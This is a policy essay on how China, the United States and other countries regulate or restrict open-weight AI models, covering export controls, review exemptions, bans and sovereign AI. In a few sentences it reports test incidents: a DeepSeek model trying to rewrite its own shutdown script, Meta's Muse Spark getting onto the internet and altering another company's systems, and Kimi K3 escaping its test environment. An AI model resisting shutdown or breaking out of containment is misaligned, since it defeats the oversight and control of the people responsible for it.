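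Chinese supporters of open source give economic reasons as well as strategic ones. Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, that developers can adapt an open model for a special purpose without paying the full cost of training. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues that openness has made AI a tool, teacher and partner for ordinary workers, but that these benefits won't come automatically. It calls for "responsible open-source AI".

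Gou Husheng, who chairs a state-owned engineering consultancy, puts more weight on autonomy. Gou argues that open cooperation turns into dependence if a country lacks its own core technology, but that a country that closes itself off becomes a "technology island". Gou warns against both braking hard out of fear and accelerating without restraint. China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance strikes a similar balance by promoting the open flow of non-sensitive resources.

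Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, argued for lighter rules in June 2025. Fu wrote that regulators shouldn't copy rules for closed models onto open ones, because open development produces its own controls: developers govern themselves, communities examine the work, people find vulnerabilities sooner, and safety research is easier to see. Fu proposed that regulators classify open-source AI by risk and divide duties among developers, deployers, platforms and users, "using ecosystem-building to control risks and allocate responsibility".

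Fu is right that no single party can do all the work, and a rule that put every duty on developers would require things they can't do. But community scrutiny is better at finding flaws than at removing them from copies, and it offers little protection against someone who deliberately strips out the safeguards. Sharing responsibility can also leave a task unassigned, so any division of duties has to specify who warns users and who issues the correction. Alibaba publishes the Qwen models and runs ModelScope, so it would gain from lighter duties on both developers and hosts.

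### The burden on small developers

China Policy warns that filing, evaluation and ongoing management are most burdensome for the individual developers and small firms that open source was supposed to help. This is plausible because much of the cost is fixed. Whether a company has a thousand users or ten million, it has to prepare an assessment, answer the regulator's questions and have someone available in an emergency.

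The system limits the burden in several ways. A student who only publishes weights doesn't need to file, and a small firm whose product calls a filed model can register instead. The 330 registrations in 2025, more than three times the total from all previous years, suggest that many firms could manage this. However, the count leaves out anyone who gave up, and it doesn't separate small firms from new products by large ones. The CAC could resolve much of the uncertainty about the burden by publishing applicants' sizes, how long applications take and how many applicants withdraw.

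Under the simpler procedure, a firm that calls a large company's filed model avoids work that it would face if it fine-tuned and served an open model itself. This may push small firms towards hosted services and away from the independence that open weights offer. Regulators could reduce this effect by letting firms that adapt a model reuse the original developer's assessment and test only what they changed, much as European law limits such firms' duties to their own modifications.

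### Will Beijing limit open releases?

By the summer of 2026, several observers expected tighter rules. Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) argued that limits might now be necessary. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggested that the government may introduce "tiered governance", which would still allow most releases.

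Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government hasn't decided whether to do so. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping demanded security and control while also calling for China to encourage open source. Some took that call as a settled commitment. Webster points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and he infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials didn't see them as an unacceptable risk.

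The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because officials may have had no routine way to assess a model before its release. The benefits of open models are easier to identify. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and staff to start-ups, and undercut expensive American rivals. They also help companies that don't have enough chips to serve many users while training their next model.

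Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, because people in China still need monitored platforms to reach a large audience, the models have some political limits trained into them, and the best ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. When he wrote in August, British and American testers had placed Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models in hacking. AISI has since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. This weakens one reason for official calm, but anyone can still download the model.

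Export law may matter sooner. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Companies could still export technologies in the "restricted" category if they followed the required procedures. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine management that isn't aimed at any particular country.

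The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Within China, by contrast, hosted services carry the heavier duties. If the final rules treat a public download as an export, developers would have serious difficulty complying, because officials normally license transfers to known recipients and a public download has no fixed list of them. A headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* nevertheless described the controls as "not the end of open weight". That seems right for now, because the reported bans concern sensitive data and state systems, which ordinary commercial models may not involve.

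Companies have also begun to set their own limits, as Z.AI did in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December requiring separate internal approvals for a hosted service and for open weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. Downloaded weights don't come with those filters, so approval of the hosted version would be little evidence that the weights were safe to publish.

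## Whether governments should review or restrict open releases

Under European law, the duties attached to an open model depend largely on its risk, while Chinese law focuses on the services that run models. The United States has no comparable federal law, so its officials are still choosing among five options available to any government: promoting open models, exempting them from rules for closed ones, reviewing them before release, controlling particular points such as chips or purchasing, or forbidding some releases. The US government already combines several of these.

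### Promoting open models

In 2024 NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied the options for models with widely available weights and advised the government to gather evidence before restricting them. Some members of Congress wanted to go further with the ENFORCE Act. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, warned that the bill could effectively stop American developers from releasing open-weight models.

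In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to encourage open models and help start-ups and academics get computing power, and it let developers decide whether to publish their models. Two weeks later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, contrasted this policy with the ban Washington had been debating a year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

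Training a leading model is expensive, and the developer can't charge for a file that anyone may copy. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government would publish criteria for performance and safety, then pay American developers whose open models met them. The government would need to promise tens of billions of dollars. Hedlin also proposes that agencies prefer secure American open models when they need to customise a model or run it themselves, and that the government encourage the leading closed laboratories to sell other American developers the right to train on their models' output.

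Hedlin's best argument is that people will download open models whatever the US government does, so it matters who makes them. The United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and a strong safety research community. It could develop safeguards that are hard to remove and spread them through models that people want to use anyway. Having leading open models would also strengthen its position in negotiations with China. If the United States proposed rules for open models without having any leading ones of its own, the Chinese government could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

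The plan would fail if the government paid for safeguards that don't last, so officials would have to base payment on worst-case tests rather than on how often the released version refuses harmful requests. Even then, a more dangerous Chinese model could still be available online, and attackers could choose whichever model was most useful to them. A safer American model would therefore do much more to protect people who adapt models carelessly than to stop attackers.

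Some private money for open models is available without a subsidy. Zhou reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Nvidia profits when more people run models on its chips, so it can support open models that earn little themselves. It has less reason to pay for safety research that doesn't sell chips.

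### Exempting open models from review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before release, but officials can't approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

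The White House finished its detailed framework for reviewing AI models at the start of August and discussed it with selected companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and that open-weight models are exempt. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky even though it is voluntary.

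Reports differ on whose open models are exempt. Ramkumar, Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describe an exemption for models made by US companies. Xinhua adds that other open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump. But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who described an exemption for open models in general.

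The question is unsettled because all these accounts rely on unnamed sources or other news reports, and the White House still hadn't published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the review covers only closed American models, the difference may have little practical effect for now, because a Chinese open model falls outside it with or without an exemption. The wording would matter if officials extended the review to foreign models, because then only American developers might be able to rely on the exemption.

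An exemption for open models is easy to administer and spares small developers a review they can't afford. It makes sense as long as open models are clearly less capable than the closed models under review. That assumption was reasonable in August, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking results have since weakened it.

The exemption also gives less scrutiny to releases that nobody can reverse. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) uses Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which would exempt that version from review. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's models might not be capable enough to need review anyway, but MacCarthy's objection would apply equally to a stronger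 model.

Keeping the framework secret also creates a problem for the developers the exemption is meant to help. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish it. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the August discussions. A start-up can't plan around an exemption if it doesn't know how the government defines an open model or what would end the exemption.

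### Reviewing open models before release

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a company should have to reduce a model's foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes the weights. Open models can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. Researchers reported that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. MacCarthy wants the administration to include open models in its review and Congress to make the review permanent and mandatory. Models that failed the review would lose access to the US market.

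Others have reached similar positions. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes the same condition for every model, with tests for cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to *Responsibility follows control*. He denied critics' accusations that Anthropic wanted to ban open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic competes with open models and could gain from rules that slow them down, although the testing requirement would also apply to its own products.

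A useful review would need much more than the June order provides. The government would have to set a capability threshold, employ enough testers, test modified versions of each model and have the legal power to refuse a release. The review would also need a deadline, so that an understaffed office couldn't block a model by doing nothing. Thirty days may be enough for the tests themselves, since CAISI needed less than that for GLM-5.2.

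Foreign developers could avoid the review by refusing to hand over unpublished weights. Officials can still test a foreign model early if its developer opens a hosted service first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 eleven days before publishing the weights. But outsiders can't freely fine-tune a hosted model as an attacker would, so they might underestimate what it can do.

Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, makes the best case against a capability threshold. It argues that one would effectively ban nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States and destroy the American companies that host and fine-tune them. These companies depend on each new generation of models being better than the last. The argument is strong if the government sets the threshold near what open models can already do and Chinese developers can't or won't pass the tests. It is much weaker if most models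 pass and officials reject only those that add a clear, serious danger. A government that proposes such a review should therefore publish the threshold and show how existing models would have fared.

### What export controls can still reach

In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule left out open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release could therefore have exempted more closed models.

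American export rules generally don't cover published material, so a developer may need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign company but not to publish the same weights for everyone. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises this result. The practical reason for it is that officials can't contain a file once people around the world have copies, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out. The Trump administration withdrew the January rule in May 2025 and doesn't enforce the licensing requirement for closed weights.

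Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". The table lists the main places where a government could act.

| Point of control | What a government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights | Require a licence before they go abroad | The control normally ends when the developer publishes |
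| Hosted access | Require a licence for foreign users | The legal basis is disputed, and users can turn to rivals |
| Advanced chips | Restrict sales and remote use | Finished models keep working |
| Platforms and cloud companies | Make them refuse a model | Foreign hosts and private machines remain |
| Government purchasing | Reject products that use a model | Private buyers can still choose it |

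In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to its hosted models Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to the availability of similar models elsewhere.

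Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had not previously treated access to a model as an export. American law does treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting someone use a hosted model "releases" the technology, because the user never receives the weights. Whatever the courts decide, controls on access to hosted models can't restrict an open model that people run themselves.

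Chips are a more dependable point of control than model weights because nobody can copy them for free. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access by Chinese companies on 16 November 2026. Controls on renting chips abroad could slow the training of future models, open or closed, including harmless ones. They would not affect weights that are already public.

An article in Just Security warns that applying export licences directly to open releases would end open access, because developers would have to check every downloader's identity. It adds that the controls would do little about domestic misuse.

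### Restricting Chinese models through hosts and purchasing

Kimi K3 made the question urgent in July 2026. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the administration considered putting its developer, Moonshot, on the Entity List, which restricts exports to companies that the government considers security risks. It also considered an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the list for allegedly copying American models by distillation.

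An Entity List designation would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but wouldn't by itself remove copies of Kimi K3 from people's computers. Liability for hosts would affect availability more directly. Hugging Face and the big cloud companies have American offices and money to lose, so they would probably remove the models quickly, though foreign platforms would still offer them.

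Congress has focused on the AI models the government itself uses. The defence law of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Two proposals would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would cover ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and any model substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

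Without the derivative clause, a contractor could rename a Chinese model and sell it. But the clause would be hard to obey. Derivatives are so difficult to trace that an honest contractor might be unable to prove that its supplier's model wasn't derived from a Chinese one. Zhou expects that companies with government customers may avoid Chinese models altogether, even in products the rules don't cover.

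There is a good argument for acting before agencies come to depend on a model. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural phone networks, but the approved costs reached $4.98 billion and the work is still unfinished six years later. Sharma draws this comparison but accepts that models are easier to replace than radio towers. A purchasing rule is therefore less urgent for a simple chatbot than for a model that an agency has built into many systems.

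### What a ban would look like

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. The answer depends on whom the ban would bind:

- A ban on publication would tell American developers not to release weights above a certain capability. Officials could enforce it fairly easily, but it wouldn't bind developers in Hangzhou or Paris.
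- A ban on distribution would apply to platforms and cloud companies. It would make a model harder to find and run, though copies could still spread through foreign sites and file-sharing networks.
- A ban on possession or use would bind everyone with a copy. It would reach private machines in law, but officials would have to search those machines to enforce it.

American courts might reject any of these measures. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. These could mean narrow criteria, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a judge. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful, and thinks this is why Congress has acted only through purchasing.

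Opponents say that a ban would also be futile, because criminals would keep downloading the weights abroad while honest companies lost access. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break the law. A dangerous model available only through underground channels would not appeal to ordinary companies, and attackers would have more trouble renting servers to run it.

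MacCarthy is right that a partial ban could reduce careless and casual misuse. That argument is weaker for the misusers who matter most, since a well-funded group needs only one copy and can buy its own hardware. Unlike child abuse images, models also have legitimate uses, which a ban would take away. MacCarthy accepts that banning open models as a category is a "terrible idea" and that dealing with dangerous ones requires cooperation with China. He suggests starting with narrow technical risks that both governments want to reduce.

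The wider harms of a ban depend on how much it covers. The think tank Brookings warns that bans on Chinese open-weight models would weaken American companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them with the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States. Atlantic Council writers favor regulating "conduct, not code". This approach protects honest users well, but the police must identify attackers before they can punish them.

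### The case against restricting open weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Its many signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that restriction is the wrong response.

The signatories argue that open models help security because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and defenders need models of comparable ability to find and study threats. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that with only a few closed providers, a failure at one would affect everyone. With open models, they say, many independent teams could find and repair more faults. They ask the government to expand access to computing power, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools,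 and avoid "premature restrictions".

They also expect businesses to depend less on any single supplier, and competition among developers, hosts and chipmakers to lower prices.

The signatories don't say what evidence would make a restriction no longer premature. Many of them profit directly from selling chips, cloud services or products that run open models. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain why companies signed, since OpenAI and Google did too, and both sell closed models that compete with open ones.

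Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports an economic argument against open weights from the policy analyst Dean Ball. He calls them "inherently decelerationist" because companies will invest less in the best models if others give away something similar. The article responds that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and proprietary models. Large technology companies have kept increasing their investment while open models improved, which gives Ball's argument little support so far, though nobody can observe whether investment would have grown even faster without open models.

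### Countries that rely on other people's models

US or Chinese restrictions on open releases would also affect countries that make few leading models themselves. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of them. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 were built from scratch, and four combined the two approaches. So 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on someone else's decision to publish a model.

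These countries chose open models partly to avoid dependence. Once a ministry has downloaded the weights, no foreign supplier can switch them off. The ministry can still lose access to the next version, which matters a lot while models improve so quickly. In October 2026, Vivek Chilukuri wrote in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that China's draft export controls were a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open weights.

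Companies can withhold a model's weights without any government order. The Atlantic Council noted in July that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 had come from Chinese laboratories, but that Alibaba had kept its flagship Max models closed. In November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, again without releasing the weights. A country that built its national model on an open version of Qwen can keep using that version, but it can't assume that Alibaba will release the weights of its best models.

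Sharma adds that the weights are only one layer of an AI system. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Developers in Southeast Asia have reduced this risk by building regional models on both American and Chinese bases. Sharma wants the United States to offer open models with affordable computing power and financing, because American companies mostly sell closed models, which create the dependence these countries want to escape.

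Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a more ambitious answer, in which middle powers build a "third stack" on open models and varied hardware. They would have to agree on common standards and pool their purchasing. Until they do, their cheapest protection is to archive the models they use, train their own engineers and practise switching to another base model.

### The evidence on the main disagreements

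Much of the dispute is about whether defenders gain as much from open weights as attackers do. Defenders at Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help, and attackers have used DeepSeek's models. These examples can't show which group gains more, and no study has measured that for open release as a whole.

The industry letter's argument about defenders supports giving them capable models, but vetted access could do that without giving the models to everyone. The Hugging Face case is a good reply, since approval for vetted access might have come too late. The balance probably also differs by field. The case for restricting biological capabilities is stronger than the case for restricting general hacking skills, because biological defences take much longer to prepare than software patches.

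A second disagreement is whether limits in one country merely send users elsewhere. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open models rose from under 2% to about 61% of traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The figure overstates Chinese models' share of all AI use because OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, but it shows that many developers will use Chinese models. An article in Just Security therefore seems right that shutting down American open-weight development would mostly send users to Chinese models.

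But this is an argument against restricting only American developers. A rule that every model must pass the same tests before it enters the US market would also apply to the Chinese alternative. Such a rule wouldn't protect people abroad, and a criminal could still get a foreign copy. The argument also doesn't justify every American release. If an American model were far more dangerous than any open rival, withholding it would reduce what attackers could get, at least until someone else caught up.

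Delaying a release gives defenders more time only until an equally capable open model appears elsewhere. Suppose Tamarack would be the most capable open model in the world, and an equally capable foreign one will appear 60 days after Tamarack's planned release. A 30-day delay gives defenders 30 extra days, and a 60-day delay gives them 60. A six-month delay also gives them only 60, but Tamarack's developer and users lose the benefits of its release for another four months.

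Nobody knows when the rival will release its model, but governments can estimate the date from past releases. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by months, which already gives defenders time to prepare, though Kimi K3.1 Pro may have shortened that lag. The 30 days in the June order would usefully extend that time only if officials told software maintainers about the flaws they found, or if the test results changed the decision to publish.
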